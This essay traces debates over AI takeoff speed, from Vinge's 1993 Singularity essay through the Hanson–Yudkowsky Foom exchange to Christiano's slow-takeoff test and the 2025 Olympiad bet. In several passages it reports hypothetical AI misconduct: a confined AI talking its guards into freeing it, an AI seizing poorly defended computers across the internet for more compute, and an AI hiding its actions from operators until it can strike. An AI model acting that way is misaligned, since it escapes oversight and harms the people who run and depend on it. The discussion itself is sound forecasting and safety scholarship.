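# Vinge's 1993 hard-takeoff claim, the takeoff debates and the observed pace of AI progress

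## What Vinge claimed, from 1993 to 2010

The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "the technological Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the future stop working. "Takeoff" usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level, together with the change in the world that follows. A hard takeoff finishes within hours, days or weeks, and a soft takeoff lasts years or longer. Vinge brought the Singularity to a wide public in 1993 and thought a hard takeoff quite possible. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters have argued about the speed of takeoff ever since.

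Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University from 1972 to 2000, and three of his novels won the Hugo Award for science fiction. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), he first used "singularity" for the advent of superhuman intelligence on a panel at an AI conference in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. He wrote his best-known essay on it for a symposium at NASA's Lewis Research Center on 30 and 31 March 1993. According to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the organisers wanted to encourage thinking about the science that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. Vinge, one of four keynote speakers, argued that the human era would end in a few decades.

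He was building on the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, and that someone would more likely than not build one in the twentieth century.

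The passage that Vinge quotes from Good gives no duration for the intelligence explosion, and Vinge added the claim about speed. Good's argument would hold whether each generation of machines needed ten years or an afternoon to design the next.

### The five claims of the 1993 essay

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, runs several predictions together. They can fail separately:

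- Superhuman intelligence arrives within about thirty years. So that nobody could accuse him of a sliding deadline, Vinge added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.
- Once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress speeds up. Part of that progress is the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale.
- The event that sets this off is likely to be unexpected, perhaps even by the researchers who cause it.
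- The change is probably faster than any earlier technical revolution, and the Post-Human era has begun "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event.
- Symptoms appear beforehand, among them the automation of higher and higher-level jobs.

Vinge based his dates mainly on hardware trends. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI itself, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He tied the first three to computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the time might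 be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power.

Vinge thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains, because writing the software would take false starts and experiments. This order matters for the speed of takeoff, because the first working program would have spare computing power from its first day. It could run faster than a person, or in many copies, without waiting for new chips.

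He also described how he might be wrong. If designers could not automate their increasingly complex work, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and superhuman intelligence would never emerge. Ten years later he thought software was the more serious obstacle, and offered a half-joking rule that software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware it runs on.

Vinge's predictions of symptoms and of surprise are compatible because the symptoms are slow trends across society, while the surprise concerns one experiment in one laboratory. Vinge expected machines to take over better and better jobs until only a small elite did truly productive work and the long-predicted technological unemployment finally arrived. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace in months, where they had once needed decades. In the laboratory, the staff protest after the experiment that "all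 our previous models were catatonic" and that they were only adjusting some parameters. Vinge often used the image of an avalanche, which fits both predictions because a skier can see that a slope is heavy with snow without knowing which step will release it.

This makes the essay harder to refute than it seems. Ten years of steady, visible automation would fit it and would not be evidence against a sudden ending. Stronger evidence against the essay would be superhuman intelligence arriving in small steps that researchers had forecast, with no single result that surprised them.

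In replies to a group of critics in 1998, Vinge named some signs that are easier to check. Two were lasting technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving between sectors, and an end to crippling shortages of scientists and engineers at research organisations. He also suggested watching how people build very large software systems. He would bet against the Singularity if the work remained deterministic engineering, but thought it was probably on its way if builders turned to non-deterministic, biological methods. In that case, within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems.

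### Why machines would be faster

Vinge based his case for speed on an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, and natural selection tests each change on living creatures. Humans can imagine the results of an action and drop bad ideas without trying them, which Vinge estimated lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He expected computers to run such simulations much faster still, and concluded that the world after that step would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals. When he restated the argument in 1998, he put the human gain over natural selection at several orders of magnitude and thought it plausible that the next gain would look vertical compared with the human phase. The economist Robin Hanson quoted this passage to dispute its timing.

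The analogy gives a ratio, which implies a duration only once it is clear what the ratio multiplies. If, for illustration, a thousandfold speed-up applied to everything in thirty years of ordinary research, the thirty years would shrink to eleven days, or about 260 hours, close to a figure that Vinge gave later. But if one per cent of those years went on things that no simulation can speed up, such as growing cells, building factories or getting permission, that part would still take more than three months. A transition of days therefore requires nearly all of the work to be thinking, and the comparison with natural selection gives no reason to believe that it is.

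Vinge distinguished two ways a machine could surpass people. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. He introduced it to show why nobody could safely confine such a machine. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have about 19,000 years of thought for each week outside, and could use that time to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Strong superhumanity is a better mind, which speed alone does not produce. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. The result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

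The evolutionary argument is mostly about speed, so it best supports weak superhumanity. The claim that existing models of the future stop working depends on strong superhumanity, since people can at least roughly imagine what a very fast human would do. Vinge thought that most speculation relied too much on the weak kind. His later definition clearly refers to the strong kind. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) describes creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", and says that events after their arrival would be as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. The word "singularity" came from mathematics, where it can simply mean a place at which some regular behaviour breaks down, as Vinge (2005) explained in the notes for a talk. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

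### From "a day or two" to "a matter of hours"

The 1993 essay uses the phrase "in a matter of hours" to describe fiction. In a bracketed aside, Vinge remarks that Greg Bear paints such a picture in "Blood Music", a story published in *Analog* in June 1983 and later expanded into a novel. A revised text of the essay, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), omits the aside. Vinge was less specific about timing in the real world. He wrote that the old rules would go "perhaps in the blink of an eye", but in the next sentence he expected developments that people had thought were a million years away to happen "in the next century". He mentions a day or two and a month or two when asking what follows the triggering event, and admits that he has only analogies to answer with.

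Vinge was no more exact in the next few years. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived in Elon University's predictions database, he called his claim "very narrow". He said that if people ever make machines as smart as themselves, it is a small leap to imagine smarter ones soon afterwards. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, from Damien Broderick's book about the Singularity, Vinge asks what people, or the first such machine itself, would build five months after that machine.

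In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to an email list, Vinge (1998) ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood. He put "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first, meaning a sudden transition arising from huge numbers of small networked processors. Second was no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Two outcomes tied for third: the amplification of human intelligence by computers, which he agreed might develop slowly, and "Metaman", in which humanity and its networks gently become a superhuman being. He gave no probabilities and called the exercise foolish, so he may have given even the first outcome well under even odds. He was firmer in his replies to critics that month. When the philosopher Max More attacked the assumption that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks, Vinge answered that he did expect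 a "superfast" transition, but that a soft takeoff would be much safer and he hoped for one.

In 2003, when he annotated the essay, Vinge first gave his own figure in hours for the length of a takeoff. A later anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader*, reprinted the annotated text as Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013). He defined a hard takeoff as one in which the transition to superhuman control takes "just a few hundred hours", and cited "Blood Music" as the example. A soft takeoff takes decades, perhaps more than a century. He did not predict which kind would come. The worst form of takeoff he could think of was an arms race in which two states each run a secret project for superhuman power. The equivalent of decades of espionage might then happen in the last few hours, with all human judgment given up to some very destructive goal.

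Vinge gave shorter versions of both definitions two years later, at a conference called Accelerating Change. A hard takeoff now took "perhaps less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors", while a soft one took years, and people might dispute when it began and ended. Neither definition covers a transition that lasts several months, although the 1993 essay had mentioned a month or two. The phrase "without obvious precursors" is also hard to reconcile with the symptoms described in that essay. His notes partly resolve this by comparing the warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, which show that one may happen but give no useful date.

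In his 2005 notes, Vinge called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing". He thought its onset would resemble a natural disaster more than a social change, and that planning for it might be impossible. It could start as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as an accidental marketing success, or as the climax of an arms race. He thought a ban on research would be futile and instead recommended work on intelligence amplification, done in public and open to as many people as possible. He conceded that this might not slow the transition, but thought it might let researchers keep up with events near the end, leaving some room for thought and control.

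Vinge first used the phrase "hard takeoff" for a scenario of his own in 2008. In March he told David Orban that a takeoff of about a hundred hours sounded "very scary", and that most of his friends who discussed the Singularity found it terribly unlikely. He did not predict it, but he could imagine the whole thing happening "in an afternoon", as Orban (2024) reports in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. In June, Vinge's *Signs of the singularity* (2008), an essay in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, described a group exploring the parameters of its general theory until one of its experiments finally works. The result transforms the world "in just a matter of hours", in the passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*. Gizmodo summarizes this as the probable course of events, but in the quoted passage Vinge gives his grounds only for "the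 possibility of hard takeoff" and says that deliberate research would probably be the cause.

He gave two reasons. One was the Slammer worm, malicious software that he recalled to Orban as having reached nearly every vulnerable machine in the world within about twenty minutes. The other was the rise of humans among the animals, in particular Stone Age hunters, who learned new ways to hunt far faster than natural selection could have produced them. The worm is good evidence that working software can spread across a network in minutes, but it did not improve as it spread, so it has no bearing on how long a machine would need to improve itself. The hunting example repeats the 1993 analogy. It shows that one rate of change can be much faster than another, but it gives no basis for an estimate in hours.

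In notes for a talk at an AI conference in July 2010, Vinge (2010) no longer mentioned a takeoff within hours. He kept the window of 2005 to 2030 and still called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the fairly near future. But he now thought the Cambrian explosion, the sudden appearance of a great variety of complex animals about half a billion years ago, was perhaps a closer precedent than the rise of humankind. It had taken millions of years, and he thought the coming era could see as much variety and change "in decades". He also wrote that people with modest enhancements were in a position to keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them, which they could not do if the takeoff lasted only hours. The notes do not withdraw the hard takeoff, and decades of change could follow an abrupt start, but they describe something closer to the soft takeoff he had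 hoped for.

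## Early objections and the Foom debate, 1998 to 2013

In 1998 Robin Hanson, the economist who had disputed Vinge's timing, organised a public discussion of the Singularity. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the idea wandered too widely to test any one part of it, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. From 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped technology would radically extend human abilities.

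### The 1998 argument about timing

Hanson's own comment challenged the inference from smarter machines to faster progress. He wrote that some readers pictured a single engineer whose job is to make itself 1 per cent smarter, and who then repeats the job slightly faster. If the job never gets harder, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, if the first step takes a month and the engineer works 1 per cent faster after each one, infinitely many steps fit into 101 months, or a little over eight years. But if each step is also 1 per cent harder than the last, every step takes a month, and the engineer improves by about 13 per cent a year. If the difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows down.

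Hanson expected improvements to get harder, because people make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and each further year eventually adds less to what a student can produce. Factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average IQ scores had climbed steadily throughout the century, even though each generation was better placed to work out how to teach the next. His best example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Computers had for decades made chip engineers "smarter" in practice, but their design problems had become harder as their tools improved, and Moore's law had not accelerated.

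Hanson also distinguished the size of the economy from its growth rate. He argued that faster or cleverer calculation makes some kinds of production cheaper, so world output jumps once and then grows at about the old rate. He allowed that a bigger economy might grow somewhat faster, but that effect had been at work for millennia, so it gave no reason to expect more than the historical trend. Vinge, however, had in mind a series of improvements, each leading to the next, and one-time jumps can raise the growth rate if they come closer and closer together. Whether they would depends on how difficult the improvements are, so this argument depends on Hanson's first.

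Max More objected that thinking is only part of the work, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He did not doubt that people could build a human-level machine, but thought the step from there to superintelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. Most people Vinge had talked to doubted the first step and found the second easy to believe. More pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists had not yet used it to make anyone much smarter. A superintelligence would also need money and the cooperation of others, would have to wait for the results of experiments, and would mostly work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. Businesses had used computers for decades before the gains in productivity became visible, because they first had to reorganise their work.

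Max More made an exception if advanced robotics and nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) arrived before the superintelligence. His argument is strong for anything that involves factories, patients or governments, but weaker for a program rewriting a program, which may need only electricity and computing time from outside. A superintelligence could therefore appear quickly and still need years to change the world.

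Vinge answered both men by repeating the analogy between human imagination and natural selection. Hanson reduced the analogy to the rule that faster processors bring faster progress, and gave two counterexamples. Growth had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. During the twentieth century, computer processors had become vastly faster, but the rate of growth had changed little. Hanson added that even if the rule were true, Vinge would still have to say how much a given gain in processor speed accelerates progress.

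The programmer Hal Finney defended Vinge against the second counterexample. He suggested that computers still did too small a share of the world's thinking to affect growth, and that there might be a threshold below which they hardly mattered. If computing power kept growing, machines would do most of the world's thinking within a few decades. Hanson replied that growth would then follow the growth of computing power, which doubled about every two years. That is more than seven times as fast as an economy that doubles every fifteen years, but far slower than a transition in days.

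Vinge reduced his position to two claims, neither about speed: superhuman intelligence looked achievable within years, and it would bring kinds of progress that people would understand less well than past advances. On 16 September Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing but would not elaborate on or defend them.

The complaint was fair, and Hanson made the stronger case. His first counterexample does little to weaken Vinge's claim, since Vinge could agree that other things also speed up growth. The second put the burden of proof on Vinge, and Finney's answer leaves a fast transition possible but gives no reason to expect one. But all of Hanson's evidence for rising difficulty came from work done by people, and none of it involved research that produced a better researcher.

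### How Yudkowsky thought a Foom would happen

One of the thirteen commentators, the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, did describe how a sudden transition might work. He wrote in 1998 that a "seed" AI far below human level could start rebuilding itself, and that the whole ascent might take a fraction of a second. He mostly asserted this at the time, but ten years later he argued for it in a long exchange with Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom", which imitates the sound of something going up very fast, was their word for an intelligence explosion inside a single AI project that leaves the rest of the world behind.

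The case for a hard takeoff centres on an AI that rewrites its own design. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, pointed out that in earlier kinds of progress the thing doing the improving had stayed roughly constant. Natural selection improved brains, and brains improved technology, but technology did not redesign the brain. Yudkowsky compared the difference to that between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. If the investor spends the interest, the total earned grows linearly, y = mt. If the investor uses it to buy more bonds, the growth rate depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially.

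Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall quickly, because each improvement led to too little further improvement, or to improve at a runaway pace. A transition at a comfortable pace would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate. He called this the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought an AI was very unlikely to pass through it.

Hanson's engineer shows that the range of gentle outcomes is wider than this suggests. If each step is 0.9 per cent harder than the last, the engineer's extra 1 per cent of speed only just outweighs the added difficulty. The process still runs away in the mathematical sense, because the steps get shorter and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, but that time is now about 84 years. Phil Goetz, a commenter on the post, made a related objection. Yudkowsky had written that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, so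 Goetz asked how he could rule out one that took six months. Yudkowsky answered that nobody needs to know an asteroid's exact path to estimate how small a region of space it must pass through to hit the Earth. Astronomers can measure that region, but Yudkowsky had only his judgement that the range of gentle outcomes was narrow.

Yudkowsky's second point was that an AI could speed up by making better use of existing hardware. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, but that would cut the fifty years to five. Later improvements would also run on the larger system, so each would have more effect. He saw unused speed inside each chip as well. Processors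 in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. Once somebody discovered how to make computers think well, he argued, high-quality thought could suddenly run at the processors' faster speed.

Yudkowsky took his third point from human evolution. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of human DNA, and a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human. That might mean a few last changes to a design can turn a mediocre mind into an extremely capable one. Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion, because humans and chimpanzees had evolved separately for long enough to accumulate many complex adaptations. The comparison still counts in one respect against Hanson's argument about diminishing returns, because Hanson had given no reason why the easy improvements should run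 out near the human level. Even if designers exhausted them early, they might do so far above that level.

Yudkowsky said that by "fast" he meant "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He expected the real explosion around when an AI could write its own textbook on AI, or earlier. He gave his reasons for the timescale in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 consecutive operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He thought this was a narrow window among the possible durations of a Foom, so a given Foom would probably fall outside it. The count is useful only if consecutive operations limit the work. If the AI has to wait for experiments, new chips or long training runs, the relevant unit is the length of one of those, and a window from a week to a century is very wide.

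Yudkowsky did not insist on the shorter times, and wrote that a Foom lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson replied that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep a secret for two years. Another commenter objected that a longer Foom would give a second project more time to start its own. A takeoff within hours was thus less important to Yudkowsky's argument than to the hard takeoff Vinge described in the same year. Yudkowsky's argument required one project to stay ahead until it was too powerful to stop.

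### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson also believed in sudden accelerations, and thought there had been three. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) modelled estimates of world output since two million BC as a combination of three periods of steady exponential growth, which he named hunting, farming and industry. According to figures that Saint-Andre's *Phase Shifts* (2004) took from Hanson, the economy doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting, 900 under farming and 15 under industry. The first change made growth 250 times faster, and the second 60 times faster. Hanson suggested in 2000 that the transition to farming was sharp because farming largely replaced hunting, while the transition to industry was smoother because industry worked alongside farming.

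Hanson thought a fourth growth mode might follow. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article for general readers, he expected machine intelligence to bring a more dramatic break than farming or industry had. According to the article's figures, as quoted by Econlib (2008), growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times, and the economy would then double in "somewhere from a week to a month". The arithmetic is a little off, because dividing a fifteen-year doubling time by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would start doubling every year within three years of its first clear sign. Two years after that, output might have grown a millionfold.

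Hanson's favoured route was brain emulation, which means scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and running a computer model that processes signals in the same way. Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) describes an economy of such "ems" that doubles every month or faster, after a transition of less than a decade. A company could copy a skilled em as cheaply as any other software, so the supply of skilled workers could grow as fast as factories could build computers.

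Hanson and Yudkowsky were much closer on speed than their reputation suggests. Both expected the world to change beyond recognition within a few years of the right invention. Hanson expected the change to happen across the whole economy, with many firms selling to and copying each other, whereas Yudkowsky expected it to happen inside one project while everyone else made little progress.

Emulation has since fallen far behind machine learning, and Scott Alexander argues in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that this probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. But the argument from growth modes does not depend on emulation. In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson still expects a transition to an economy dominated by AI, perhaps in forms more alien than emulations. He predicts it will last roughly a decade and says another acceleration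 could follow within a year or two.

### Whether one project could pull away

To test the idea of a lone winner, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It keeps its best inventions to itself and uses them to build better ones, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers would help people build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with early forms of hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have ever had such a large lead in such a general technology. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

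Hanson concluded that a powerful tool needs a few large insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a big community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop had been too weak because better software did not give the team better brains. The example does not settle the matter, since an AI would be improving its own intelligence, which Engelbart could not do for his team, but it is good evidence that a large lead in ideas can fail to become a large lead in anything else.

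This stemmed from a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, which a small group with a few deep insights could supply. He thought a small pool of teachers, and later a large store of electronic data, could provide the rest. He later cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from the rules alone, in support of this view. The language models that now lead the field partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. They acquire a very wide range of skills with fairly simple and general methods, as Yudkowsky expected. But building one takes enormous amounts of computing power, and many groups have contributed to the methods. That makes it hard to picture the scenario Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky, in which a cheap project in a basement overtakes everyone unnoticed.

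Hanson also listed conditions that make the best competitor's lead larger or smaller. A lead grows when early wins help bring later ones, or when success depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks when information leaks, when rivals share technical standards, or when firms buy from each other, since a supplier gains from its customer's success. On this view, projects that trade partial advances would tend to rise together. He thought the gains from farming and industry had spread more evenly than those from the rise of humans, mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

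Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to the overview page of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Afterward, Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks whichever past events suit it and refuses to leave them. Hanson replied in *Foom Debate, Again* that he claimed only a weak prior, a starting estimate from the few events of the right kind. He argued that dozens of factors in growth had come and gone over millions of years, but growth rates had jumped and stayed high only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more new factor, and most new factors had not had such an effect.

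This is a reasonable place to start, but three transitions are weak evidence for a trend towards more equal gains, and all three left human brains unchanged or changed them very slowly. Yudkowsky's main precedent, the gap between chimpanzees and humans, is a single case. It was better to study the returns themselves.

Yudkowsky attempted that in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report reprinted at the end of the book. He examined the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or whether an AI that spends thought on improving its own thinking gains enough to make the next improvement at least as quickly. He compared the process to a nuclear pile, in which the reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one further neutron, and otherwise dies away. He also explained why Hanson's growth models did not satisfy him. An economy of emulated humans might double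 in months, but none of its members would be smarter than the smartest person alive.

The evidence in the report is mixed. Human brains grew several times larger under fairly steady selection, which suggests that the benefits of extra brainpower continued to outweigh its drawbacks. But chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength, and the chip industry needed ever more research to sustain Moore's law. Yudkowsky gave most weight to evolution because it is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. He hoped researchers would turn the question into models they could check against data, but did not produce a numerical estimate himself.

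The size of the returns also affects whether one project could pull away from the others. The leaks and trades that Hanson relied on take time, because a rival has to learn of an advance, copy it and put it to use. Followers can keep up if each improvement leads only slowly to the next, but if the returns are high enough, the leader may be far ahead before rivals have done any of this.

A three-month lead, for example, is short only if progress is slow enough. If a leader's capability doubled every month, as Hanson expected of a future economy, a follower three months behind would have one eighth of the leader's capability. If a Foom took a week, the follower would still be using systems from before it began.

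## Christiano's slow takeoff and the models of takeoff speed, 2018 to 2026

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano revived the case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He thought he disagreed with believers in a fast takeoff mainly about the period before superintelligent AI, and much less about what would follow it. In September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on the essay section by section and then argued with Christiano in an online chat. *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) contains both the commentary and the chat.

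### A test based on world output

Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and he called this a slow takeoff. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. World output now grows a little under 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano thought AI that could produce 50 per cent growth would probably come years, rather than months or decades, before AI that could produce 100 per cent.

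"Slow" is therefore misleading. Vinge's soft takeoff would last decades, while Christiano expected the most dramatic part of takeoff to take a few years. Richard Ngo criticises Christiano's reasoning in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but still considers Christiano's continuous takeoff much faster than in any mainstream view.

Christiano's forecast would fail if AI went from human level to far beyond it in 18 months, with no four-year doubling of world output first. That would not make Vinge right, since the transition would still have taken more than a hundred times as long as his 100 hours. A world could also pass Christiano's test, which is about whether large economic changes come first, and still go through a very short final stage. In a scenario Yudkowsky imagined, an AI persuades voters to accept open borders and more housing, which doubles world output over four years, and then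 a different AI ends the world without further warning.

Yudkowsky expected no such changes. He thought growth would stay near 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He thought the economy was held back by the need for permission rather than a lack of cleverness, since designers could already produce a vaccine in a day but had to wait years to sell it. This is a good objection to measuring takeoff by economic output, because slow regulation could hide a gradual rise in AI capabilities.

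### Whether a weaker version comes first

Christiano's main argument for slow takeoff has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody normally builds it earlier. The second is that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much. He thought history supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Investors also have a motive to fund the weaker AI first. If an AI that could take over the world is worth a certain sum to train, then half that sum would have been well spent six months earlier on an AI that could only transform the world, because its owner would collect six months of enormous profits.

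Yudkowsky largely accepted the first premise but rejected the second. He argued that a precursor can contain 95 per cent of a technology and have almost none of its effect. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin used nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions. The first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction did very little an hour earlier, when it was almost critical. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to existing AI methods but broke the trend in Go performance. He also thought an AI's behaviour could change suddenly while its abilities improved smoothly. An AI that could conceal 95 per cent of its actions from its operators would wait to strike until it could conceal all of them.

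Christiano answered that computer Go had been underfunded. He said individual programmers had set the standard until a large laboratory took up the problem, and even then the jump equaled only a few years of ordinary progress. He expected trillions of dollars to go into AI before a takeoff, which would leave few easy gains for a newcomer to find. He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if spending instead jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky replied that investment on Christiano's scale was close to "prohibited" on his own model, because regulators would stop AI from earning enough to justify it. This was one of the few points in the exchange where they expected observably different things before a takeoff.

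Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. If the last AI before the powerful one is as economically useless as a chimpanzee, there will be no four-year doubling. He answered that natural selection did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. A simple change that would have made them much better at science or technology could go unused for millions of years because it did little for their survival. AI companies select directly for usefulness and would adopt such a change as soon as they found it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the chimpanzees' case to a firm that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, and whose sales leap when it opens one only because management had neglected something obvious.

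Yudkowsky granted that progress towards general ability should look somewhat different when people aim for it. But he argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have opened up a huge range of new skills at once, including ones no ancestor had practised, such as building nuclear plants. He thought AI researchers could come across a similar change. He described the systems of 2021 as general in a "weirdly shallow" way and thought the deeper kind had not yet been found.

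Christiano explains why the human case might not repeat itself, and Yudkowsky shows in reply that it still could, but neither gives a duration. Scott Alexander tries to estimate one by analogy with evolution. About 7 million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian explosion separate humans from their chimpanzee-like ancestors, and the same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about a year. He calls the comparison forced. Yudkowsky preferred to count the last 10,000 years, in which humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI. On Alexander's scale, that is about twelve hours. Because the result depends so heavily on which stretch of prehistory someone picks, this method cannot settle how long a takeoff would last.

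### When machines overtake the researchers

Christiano again argued that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before it was great at it. In his account, AI at some point doubles the productivity of the whole field of AI research, then might double it again six months later, and again three months after that. He asked why machines would overtake human researchers only once they could double their capability in ten seconds, when a doubling time of about a year would already put them ahead. If one system could go through a Foom in a day, he argued, some system years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have done it first.

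Yudkowsky answered with his old comparison to a nuclear pile, whose behaviour changes hugely when a tiny design change raises the average number of further neutrons each neutron produces from 0.999 to 1.001. He thought mediocre self-improvement might come only a month or an hour before great self-improvement.

Alexander finds this hard to apply to AI, since any program that can keep improving itself is already "critical" in some sense. Coding assistants helped researchers a little in 2021, so the self-improvement loop had arguably begun. For a sudden explosion to follow, there would have to be a long period in which better AI gave no further help with research, and then a sudden jump in how much it helped. That is possible, but it is a specific prediction, and the earlier jumps Yudkowsky lists do not show that another is about to happen.

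Christiano thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. The progress they had held back could then arrive all at once. According to Alexander, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. That figure includes transitions much slower than Vinge's, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a takeoff in hours. After the debate, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus lowered their probability that Christiano's output test would come true by about 4 points, to 69 per cent.

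### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that would be settled before any takeoff. The only one they found, a rather remote one, was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians, in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, written in early 2022, Christiano put his probability at 8 per cent and recorded Yudkowsky's as more than 16. He gave 4 per cent to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. He later clarified on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the bet concerned an AI built before the contest.

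Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, which the Olympiad's coordinators graded as gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it worked from the ordinary text of the problems within the contestants' 4.5-hour limit. OpenAI had announced a gold-level result two days earlier, for a model without tools or internet access. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports this result and adds that the two systems had the same score and failed the same problem, number 6, which is usually the hardest. According to a comment under Christiano's post, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed it.

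Christiano had said in advance that if he lost, his probability of a hard takeoff would rise from 30 per cent to perhaps 50, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 per cent to about 40. The first change implies that a gold medal is a little over twice as likely if a hard takeoff is coming, which roughly matches the ratio between the two men's forecasts. He described a loss as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky.

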